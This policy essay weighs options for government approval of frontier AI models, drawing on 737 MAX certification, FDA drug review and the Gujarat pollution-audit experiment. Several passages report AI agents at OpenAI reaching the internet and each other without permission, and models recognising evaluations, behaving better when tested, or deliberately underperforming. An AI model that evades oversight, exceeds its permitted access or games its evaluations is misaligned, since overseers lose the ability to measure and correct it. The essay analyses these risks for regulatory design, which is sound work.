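The lightest alternative to requiring approval for every large training run is to make developers report on the risks of internal use. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require such reporting at the federal level and, unlike California's law, would let the government restrict internal use in an emergency. Reporting puts little burden on developers and doesn't slow research. But three months is a long time between reports, given that OpenAI's agents went from their first note to the attack on Hugging Face in two months.

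A second option is to require approval only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's safety framework is somewhat similar, since it calls for safeguards on "Critical" models during development and not only at release. A law of this kind would not affect most research. But it would be as circular as any capability threshold, and the July incident showed that the testing itself can do harm.

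The third option is to require approval before a developer gives a model wide permissions inside the company, such as letting agents change the code that trains other models, handle weights, use the internet freely or run large experiments without a person checking them. This is attractive because officials can test an existing model on the job it will do, and because a company makes such decisions far less often than it starts training runs. Engineers could still use an unapproved model as an ordinary coding assistant.

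The law would need careful wording. The agents at OpenAI used the internet and talked to each other without anyone there giving them permission, so a law that covered only the permissions a company grants would not have applied. It should instead be based on what the agents could reach if they tried, and require the developer to have skilled people attack the barriers to show that this level of access is acceptable.

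| Rule | What triggers it | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of internal risk | A date in the calendar or a serious incident | Officials might have heard about the agents' behavior in late May, if OpenAI had recognized it as serious |
| Approval above a capability level | A test result | OpenAI would have needed permission to continue, but only after testing had shown what the model could do |
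| Approval for wide permissions | A decision to give agents more access | Nothing, unless the law also covered access that agents could gain for themselves |
| Approval of training | A plan to train above a threshold | Officials could have examined the barriers before the first agent ran, if the model was large enough to count |

Reporting would work well alongside approval for wide permissions, since the reports would help officials judge whether a company's barriers hold. Requiring approval for every large training run is harder to justify at present. Its strongest benefit is better protection against theft and escape, and licensing the facility could provide most of that without a new decision for each model.

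## Gathering evidence that does not rest on the developer's word

The developer of a frontier model knows it better than anyone else and also loses the most from a bad test result. An authority that relies on the developer's account therefore gets detailed information from a source with a strong reason to slant it. Regulators of aircraft, drugs and factory pollution have the same problem, and some have handled it much better than others.

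### Four kinds of evidence

An authority would probably want four kinds of evidence before a decision. The table shows who usually controls each of them now.

| Evidence | What it should establish | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who sees the raw results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What harm the model could do or help with if nothing held it back | Mostly the developer; government laboratories and outside evaluators for some dangers | The same people | The developer; outsiders see only their own tests |
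| Attack tests on safeguards | How much effort it takes to get past filters and refusals | The attackers, within limits the developer sets | The developer's staff, hired specialists and government laboratories | The developer; attackers see their own attempts |
| Security audit | Whether a thief could take the weights | An auditor, usually working from a published standard | The auditor or the developer's security team | The developer and the auditor |
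| Safety case | Why all the evidence adds up to an acceptable risk | The developer | The developer writes it and reviewers criticize it | Reviewers see what the developer cites |

The last column is easy to underrate. Suppose a model completes 12% of a set of hacking tasks. The full record of its attempts might show that it was close to solving most of the remaining tasks when it ran out of time, or that a broken tool stopped it. An official who sees only the score would conclude that the model is bad at hacking.

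A safety case is a written argument that divides a broad claim, such as "this model can't help a novice grow a virus," into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases make gaps in the reasoning easier to find if someone looks for them. In 2006, a British military Nimrod plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified." An official inquiry found that an independent adviser had signed off on the work anyway.

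### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself. US law lets it authorize a manufacturer's own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to this program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in certain maneuvers. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The company badly wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training.

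In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed thought the software would act only in rare high-speed maneuvers, but Boeing was expanding it to work at low speeds too. The new version could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, do so repeatedly, and act on a reading from just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

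According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. Only one of the pilots stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

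On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 led MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA sent pilots emergency instructions but let the MAX keep flying. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

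China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA did not ground it until March 13. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge it properly.

Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's original approval of the 737 MAX, but several did their own reviews before letting it fly again. The European regulator examined the whole flight-control system and flew its own test flights. Canada required a way for pilots to silence a distracting false alarm. The FAA cleared the plane in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume flights until January 2023. The revised software compares readings from both sensors and acts only once per event, and MAX pilots now train in a simulator.

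### What could recur with AI

Boeing's most important failure was letting the FAA rely on an outdated description. The same thing could easily happen with AI, because outside testers often get an early version of a model and the developer keeps training it until shortly before launch. The developer should have to record exactly which weights, instructions and tools the testers examined, and treat any later difference as a change to the model.

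The split inside the FAA could also recur in the current American reviews. No single office runs them, so one team of officials may know something that would alarm another without sharing it.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and react within about four seconds. AI developers make a similar assumption when they count on a person to check each action an agent proposes. An authority should ask for a trial with tired, busy reviewers rather than accept the assumption.

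Investigators would probably have less evidence after an AI disaster than they had after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Both planes carried flight recorders, whose data soon led investigators to MCAS, the flight-control software. If someone used a downloaded model to design a virus, there might be no record at all.

Regulators may still have reason to delegate. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the MAX crashes, which happened abroad. In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it began sharing the job with Boeing again, with the two alternating weeks.

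### How the FDA checks a drug trial

Drug companies run their own trials too, but they have to give the FDA the data on each patient. FDA statisticians repeat the company's analysis and try others that the company may not have chosen. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with patients' medical records.

These visits can uncover fraud. In a large trial of the antibiotic Ketek, an Alabama doctor enrolled about 400 patients, for a fee of $400 each. FDA inspectors found that much of the data was false, and the doctor went to prison. But the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers without telling them about the problem. It approved the drug in 2004, partly on other evidence, and later restricted its use after reports of liver failure. Inspections are also rare. Between 2000 and 2005, the FDA visited only about 1% of trial sites.

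An AI authority could ask for the equivalent of patient-level data, meaning the complete record of every test attempt, including those the developer discarded. Officials with access to the model could also repeat a suspicious test the same day, whereas the FDA can't give a drug to the same patients again.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

The US government has a small laboratory for this work, CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has about $15 million this year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If five developers each released four models a year and the center spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have about $750,000 per model.

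IFP, a think tank, considers the budget too small for the center's existing duties. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, or $5 million per model on the same assumptions. FedScoop reported that Representative Obernolte offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer reported another obstacle, a House rule that stopped lawmakers from going above $20 million.

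OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the center in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026. The companies supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, and a group drawn from several departments can help with urgent tests. By May, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But it leads only unclassified evaluations (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

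The public sees little of this work. The order to stop publishing seems to apply mainly to American models, since NIST has kept posting material on models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

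The center has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and by then the administration was drawing its senior staff closer to the White House.

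Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. It also seems to get more out of its access. Transformer notes that the published safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the comparison still suggests that funding makes a difference.

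The institute is also helping to standardize testing. In July, an international network of ten members, including the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A second government's laboratory could provide an independent check on AI models, as the European regulator did for the MAX, but only if it runs its own tests instead of accepting the first laboratory's results.

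### Time and access

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but often too short to investigate a strange result and too short for the two-month virus trial in the earlier example.

What testers can learn also depends on their access to the model. Through an ordinary interface, they see only what a customer would see. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a thief could do with the weights. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning can find out why it failed a task, and those who can fine-tune it can check whether a little training brings out an ability that seemed to be missing. The deepest access is to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing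 an answer. Developers are reluctant to grant this access because it brings outsiders close to the weights.

If a law requires only "access to the model", developers would probably give testers just the ordinary interface, so the law should specify the minimum access for each kind of test.

### Models that recognize a test

Test results are useful only if the model behaves much the same after release. Frontier models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In a 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

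By 2026, models' awareness that they might be in a test was getting in the way of real safety assessments. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's tests, Apollo Research examined an early version and found that it often said it was being tested. Apollo did not give a formal assessment because it doubted that it could learn much about the model's real inclinations without a lot more work. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimated from the model's activations that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. It usually didn't mention this in its answers.

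A model that recognizes tests can cause an authority to badly underestimate how often it would commit sabotage. Suppose a model would sabotage 2% of real tasks of a certain kind, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, the authority would see about two acts of sabotage instead of 20, and would estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 10,000 tests would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong estimate.

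The authority could correct the estimate if it knew how often the model recognized a test. But suppose the model mentions its suspicion in only 300 of the 1,000 tests. If the authority discards those 300, its new estimate is two acts of sabotage in 700 tests, or about 0.3%, which is still far too low.

This problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives people or evades monitoring. It also affects capability tests if a model deliberately does badly, though fine-tuning can often bring out the hidden ability. A separate filter that blocks questions about viruses works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test, and a security audit of a data center doesn't depend on the model at all. An authority that can't trust behavioral tests should therefore give more weight to safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to get around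 them.

Testers can partly address a model's ability to recognize tests by building them from records of real work, which makes them harder to recognize, and by monitoring the model during limited internal use. They can also suppress the activations associated with the model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehavior increased in some tests. Testers need access to the model's internals for this experiment, which is a good reason for the law to require that access.

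### Government laboratories or licensed verifiers

The government could do the testing itself. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that has yet to be built. The government also has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, though it would need better access to models and more people who know how to test them. Sexton adds that government testing would give the White House another chance to interfere.

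The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on government-licensed private verifiers. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give them much better access than today's testers have. A developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on that access in its report. The verifier would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording before officials saw it. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

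The verifier's incentives are less clear. It could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, so it has a reason to report every weakness it can find. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and may drop one that reports too many weaknesses. Sexton warns that badly designed verifiers could become rubber stamps.

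The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but only for the yearly compliance audits. It leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Victims of a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence." The threat of losing the license would therefore be almost the only deterrent against poor or biased verification.

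Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than a law that fixed one method. They might if they competed for the government's approval, but as long as developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers also compete to be easy to work with.

The timetable is slow. The bill went to two House committees in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before then. Suppose the next Congress enacted the same text on July 1, 2027:

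- The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, until late December 2027.
- The bill sets no deadline for the first license. If it took six months, a verifier would be ready around the end of June 2028.
- The largest developers would have another year to hire one, until mid-2029.
- The first report could follow up to six months later, at the end of 2029.

The government would need its own testers in the meantime.

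### California's audit laws

California already has a framework for verifiers, but no developer has to use it. Governor Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a dedicated commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

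SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verifier to develop or offer a model, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer's main reason to hire one would be the possibility of a lawsuit, in which an audit that followed a recognized standard would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

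SB 813 therefore builds up a profession of auditors rather than checking any particular model. It might survive the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state auditing duties, since it doesn't impose any on developers. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, which could help because those engineers know how a developer might mislead an auditor. The requirement also gives companies that will be audited a say in how the auditors work.

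### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

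They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, the plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

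Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the new one, so skill or character can't explain the difference.

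The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or the central fund would achieve alone. AI risks are also harder to measure than pollution. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and get a number that nobody seriously disputes, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model gave meaningful help with a virus. And because there are only a few developers and qualified evaluators, an auditor randomly assigned to a company this year will probably be assigned to it again soon.

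Even so, the basic reform would be fairly easy to copy. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to jobs. Assignment would have to be random within each specialty, since an expert on viruses can't judge a data center's security. The proposal's weakest point is that the fees are "opt-in." A developer with something to hide could stay out, so the scheme would need a law requiring audits.

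The repeat measurements may be the most useful part for a small agency. If private evaluators examined 20 models a year and CAISI repeated four of those evaluations, chosen at random, it could spend $3.75 million of its present budget on each repeat, five times what it could spend per model if it tested all 20 itself. Evaluators wouldn't know in advance which of their reports the government would check. The FRONTIER Act would allow something close to this, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings.

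### Whistleblowers

Outside testers can miss things that employees know, such as a failed test that was never added to the file. California's SB 53 protects people who disclose serious risks from frontier models, which Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented as one of the law's main features. But this protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who saw agents on the internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

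Federal proposals have become weaker on whistleblower protection. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, included a section against retaliation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, lists no such section. Under the Act as summarized, anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government, but an employee who did so would get no new protection from being fired.

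A law that creates an approval gate should also protect anyone who reports that a developer's evidence is incomplete or out of date, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. In November 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots told a colleague in a message about MCAS that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The FAA received the message in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. Congress extended aviation's whistleblower protections to employees of aircraft manufacturers in December 2020.

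## Setting the standard of proof, the deadline and the default

Even good evidence leaves some doubt about a model, so a law that creates an approval gate has to specify how much doubt is acceptable, how long the authority may spend reducing it, and what happens if the authority has not decided by then.

### The basic threshold

Approving a release is the better choice only when the chance that it is dangerous is below *B* / (*B* + *L*), where *B* is the benefit of a safe release and *L* is the loss from a dangerous one. If *B* is 10 and *L* is 990, the limit is 10 / 1,000, or 1%.

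Suppose that 5% of frontier models are dangerous, and that the authority's test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 of the 500 dangerous ones and 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous (100 in 9,125), which is just over the limit. If the authority runs a second, independent test with the same error rates, only 20 dangerous models and about 8,574 safe ones pass both. The chance that a model passing both is dangerous falls to about 0.23%, and the authority should approve it.

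The second test raises the share of safe models that fail at least one test to nearly 10%. More than half of the models that fail the first test are safe (475 of 875), so a sensible authority would investigate a failure before refusing the model permanently.

The good result depends heavily on the two tests being independent. Suppose both tests question the model about viruses, and the 100 dangerous models passed the first test by hiding their knowledge. They will probably hide it again. If all 100 pass the second test while 5% of the safe models fail it by bad luck, the chance that a model passing both is dangerous is about 1.15%, slightly higher than before. But a second test that catches just one in seven of those 100 models would bring the chance below 1%. An authority should therefore prefer a mediocre test that works differently, such as fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden knowledge,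 to a second run of its best test.

The limit depends heavily on *L*. With a loss of 90 instead of 990, the limit is 10%, and the authority could approve every model without testing any. With a loss of 9,990, the limit is 0.1%, and even two independent passes aren't enough for approval.

### The value of waiting

Waiting for a second test costs something too. Say a model stays useful for ten months before better ones replace it, so that each month of delay uses up one of the ten units of benefit. After one pass, with the chance of danger at 1.1%, approving immediately would lose about one unit on average. Waiting a month for an independent second test, and approving only if the model passes, would gain about 6.3. Waiting is still worthwhile if the test takes seven months. After eight, only two units of benefit remain, the limit has dropped to 2 / 992, or 0.2%, and a second pass no longer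 gets the model under it. (This assumes that the possible loss stays the same. If competitors release equally dangerous models in the meantime, refusing this one prevents less harm.)

Waiting can be the better choice even when a model's risk is already below the basic threshold. If the first test had left a 0.8% chance of danger, approving at once would gain two units on average, but waiting a month for the second test would gain 6.9. The threshold is a poor guide whenever useful evidence is quick and easy to get.

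The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made this the core of a model of drug regulation. In Carpenter (2004), *Protection without Capture*, an agency watches results come in from trials and keeps revising its estimate of how much harm a drug does. It approves the drug at the first moment when

*m* ≤ *δA* − *w*,

where *m* is the estimated harm, *A* is the political payoff from approving, *δ* is the rate at which the agency discounts the future, and *w* is the value of waiting for more results. An agency that knew everything would accept any harm up to *δA*. A real one insists on a margin of safety, *w*, which shrinks as it learns.

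In the model, very fast approvals are rare, and some products never get an answer even though the agency never formally refuses them. Patients who organize can speed up a decision by raising *A*. Companies that submit many products also get faster approvals, because the agency starts out less uncertain about them. Carpenter shows that this familiarity can outweigh a somewhat worse safety record, and cites a 1995 government study that found shorter reviews for companies with more submissions. None of this requires bribing or lobbying the agency. An AI authority would get to know OpenAI and Anthropic well within a year. A newcomer should expect to wait longer for the same decision, and would find the wait harder to survive.

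Carpenter's model assumes that companies keep submitting products at the same rate however strict the agency is. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, let the applicant respond. The applicant pays for the research, publishes every result and can give up at any time. Their starting point is the basic threshold turned around: an evaluator who had to decide immediately would approve if the chance that the product is safe were at least *L* / (*B* + *L*), or 99% in the example. What happens next depends on the evaluator's powers:

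- If the applicant can apply only once and the evaluator can only accept or refuse, the applicant stops its research at exactly 99%.
- If the evaluator can keep asking for more, it demands more than 99%, since it benefits from the research and doesn't pay for it. Applicants respond by abandoning doubtful products sooner, including some good ones.
- If the evaluator commits to a standard in advance, it does best by choosing one that is above 99% but lower than it would demand case by case. More applicants then persist, and both sides are better off.

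An AI authority should publish its standard before developers start testing. This may be the most useful practical lesson in this literature, and it costs almost nothing to follow. Another result counts against a strong gate. When research or delay is expensive enough, society does best with the weakest evaluator, which can only accept or refuse, because a stronger evaluator ignores what its demands cost the applicant.

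Two of the assumptions fit AI badly. Developers don't publish every result, and they can keep using a model internally after giving up on its release, whereas a drug company has no such use for a drug it abandons. A standard that is too strict may therefore keep models from public view without stopping their use.

### Sixty days

American drug law has at different times treated the agency's silence as approval and as refusal. Under the 1938 act, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, recalled in an oral history for the FDA that a drug was approved automatically if the agency forgot the date. On the fifty-ninth day, someone would check that a letter had gone out for any drug that raised concerns. Kelsey had heard that the agency once missed the date.

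Thalidomide was one of Kelsey's first assignments. Her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, and the manufacturer, Merrell, hoped to have it on sale for Christmas 1960. The FDA had only about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time. But a loophole gave the agency more time. If a reviewer found an application incomplete, the review clock could start again, and this happened several times with thalidomide, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Kelsey kept asking for better evidence until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

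Another loophole in the law exempted drugs for testing. While Kelsey was holding up the application, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Ten American babies were born with deformities as a result. An AI law that exempted "previews" without limiting the number of users would invite developers to release unapproved models widely in the same way.

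The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default. They give the agency 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing. If the agency does neither, it breaks the law, but the drug still can't go on sale. An applicant that loses at the hearing can go to a federal appeals court.

The amendments also set a standard of proof without stating a probability. The agency must refuse a drug if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe," so a lack of evidence counts against the applicant. To show that a drug works, a company needs "substantial evidence," which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. An AI law would probably also have to list the kinds of evidence it requires, because nobody can measure the 5% in the worked example.

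Such a standard leaves officials a lot of discretion. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the trials he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. Requirements also tend to grow. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Thirty days, ten months and the fees

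The old default, which treats silence as consent, still applies at an earlier stage. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait. This default makes sense here but not at the point of sale, because a first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision and the company can stop it the same day, while a drug on sale reaches people whom nobody is monitoring.

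For marketing applications, the FDA now takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and only then starts the 180-day clock, according to the federal rules on eCFR. In practice, the agency's review targets matter more than that clock. It has promised to meet them since 1992 in return for fees from drug companies, which let it hire more reviewers. The standard target came down to ten months in 1997, with six months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA aimed to meet it for 90% of new drugs. No law requires the agency to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, which also reported that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

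The FDA's fee for a drug application with clinical data is now about $4.68 million, according to PolicyRisk. If developers submitted 20 frontier models a year and paid the same fee, the authority would collect about $94 million, more than six times CAISI's present budget. The fee would be small for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Critics complained that the drug fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. That worry is reasonable because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its targets with the industry first. An AI law could reduce the problem by making the fee permanent and keeping the industry out of decisions about deadlines.

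### What silence should mean

OpenAI's blueprint would bring back something like the 1938 default by letting a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Under the blueprint, Congress would set the deadline, and evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to do them.

Khan objects that the requirement would then have the least force when the agency was most overloaded. The models that got through also wouldn't be a random selection, because evaluators finish the easy cases first and strange results take longer to investigate than clean ones. A developer could make this worse by submitting its model late or burying the evaluators in documents.

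Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would only give advice, so if it missed a deadline, the public would lose some information and a warning. The same default would do far more damage in a system of prior approval, because developers could release models without a decision by waiting for an understaffed authority to miss its deadline.

| Rule | Time limit | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
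| New drug, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days, starting again if the application was incomplete | The company may sell the drug |
| New drug, since 1962 | 180 days, or longer by agreement | The drug stays off the market |
| First human trial of a drug | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress would decide | The developer may release the model |
| Khan's alternative | The same, plus a limited extension | The release waits until the extension ends |

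Khan suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or replacing the automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension helps if the evaluators need another two weeks, but if they need another year, it only postpones the question of whether a model can be released without their decision.

If silence counts as refusal, an official who never answers doesn't have to give reasons, and the applicant has no decision to appeal. A better rule would pass an overdue case to a named senior official, who would have to sign an approval or a refusal, with reasons, within a week. The developer could ask a court to order a decision but not to order the release. Because a developer can reverse a small change to a closed model, silence could count as consent to such a change, as it does for a drug trial, but it should never count as consent to publishing weights.

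### The cost of delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure what drug approval costs the public. He found that companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated that the 1962 amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. But the amendments also cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million in higher prices because of weaker competition. He put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year.

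Peltzman based the $100 million figure on how demand for new drugs changed after launch. If doctors before 1962 had been fooled into prescribing useless drugs, they should have learned from experience, and demand should have fallen in the years after launch. He found little difference between demand shortly after launch and demand four years later, so he concluded that doctors hadn't wasted much.

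The FDA attacked the study at Senate hearings the same year, as Seidman describes. Its officials pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had tried to allow for the earlier trend, and replied that "important" was a subjective label. Senator Gaylord Nelson made a more damaging criticism, that doctors' purchases are a poor guide to a drug's value. If doctors never learn which drugs are useless, demand will stay steady whether or not the drugs work, so steady demand can't show that the saving was small.

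Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Still, the complaint about delay had merit. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. Between 1968 and 1972, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Several of its staff told Seidman that one official was largely responsible, who distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA later removed some of the bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell testified that it had improved markedly. Kelsey's firmness had prevented a disaster, but a decade later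 another official with similar power held up treatments for heart disease. An approval system that depends on one person's judgment can approve something harmful or delay something useful.

The fall in new drugs after 1962 is too large to dismiss, but comparing two periods can't show how much of it the law caused, because thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. Peltzman's figures are also a poor guide to the losses an AI gate would cause. He thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in exchange for faster progress. That view is defensible when the worst case is a terrible drug that a government can take off the market, but much harder to defend if *L* includes a pandemic.

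### The cost of haste

Deadlines can cause harm too. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's target dates were more likely to have safety problems later. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the analysis. The agency found errors in the data, which Carpenter corrected, but he stood by the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the revised figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems.

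Fifteen percent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably. The deadline also may not be the cause. Reviewers clear the easy applications early and leave the doubtful ones for the last weeks, and doubtful drugs would have more problems even without a deadline. But the finding also fits Carpenter's earlier model. A deadline makes an agency decide while waiting is still valuable, and if refusing is unpleasant and missing the target is embarrassing, some officials will approve.

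Psychiatric Times quoted the researchers as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines." That is sound advice for an AI authority, which could probably shorten its reviews more safely by hiring testers than by pressuring the ones it has. It still needs some deadline, because the cardiovascular drugs show what can happen when officials are free to wait.

### Reviewing models that last a few months

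A ten-month review would be close to a ban on current models. If the authority had begun one on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it would have finished in July 2027, months after OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2, in autumn 2026. In the worked example, a model is useful for ten months, so a review of that length would eliminate the entire benefit.

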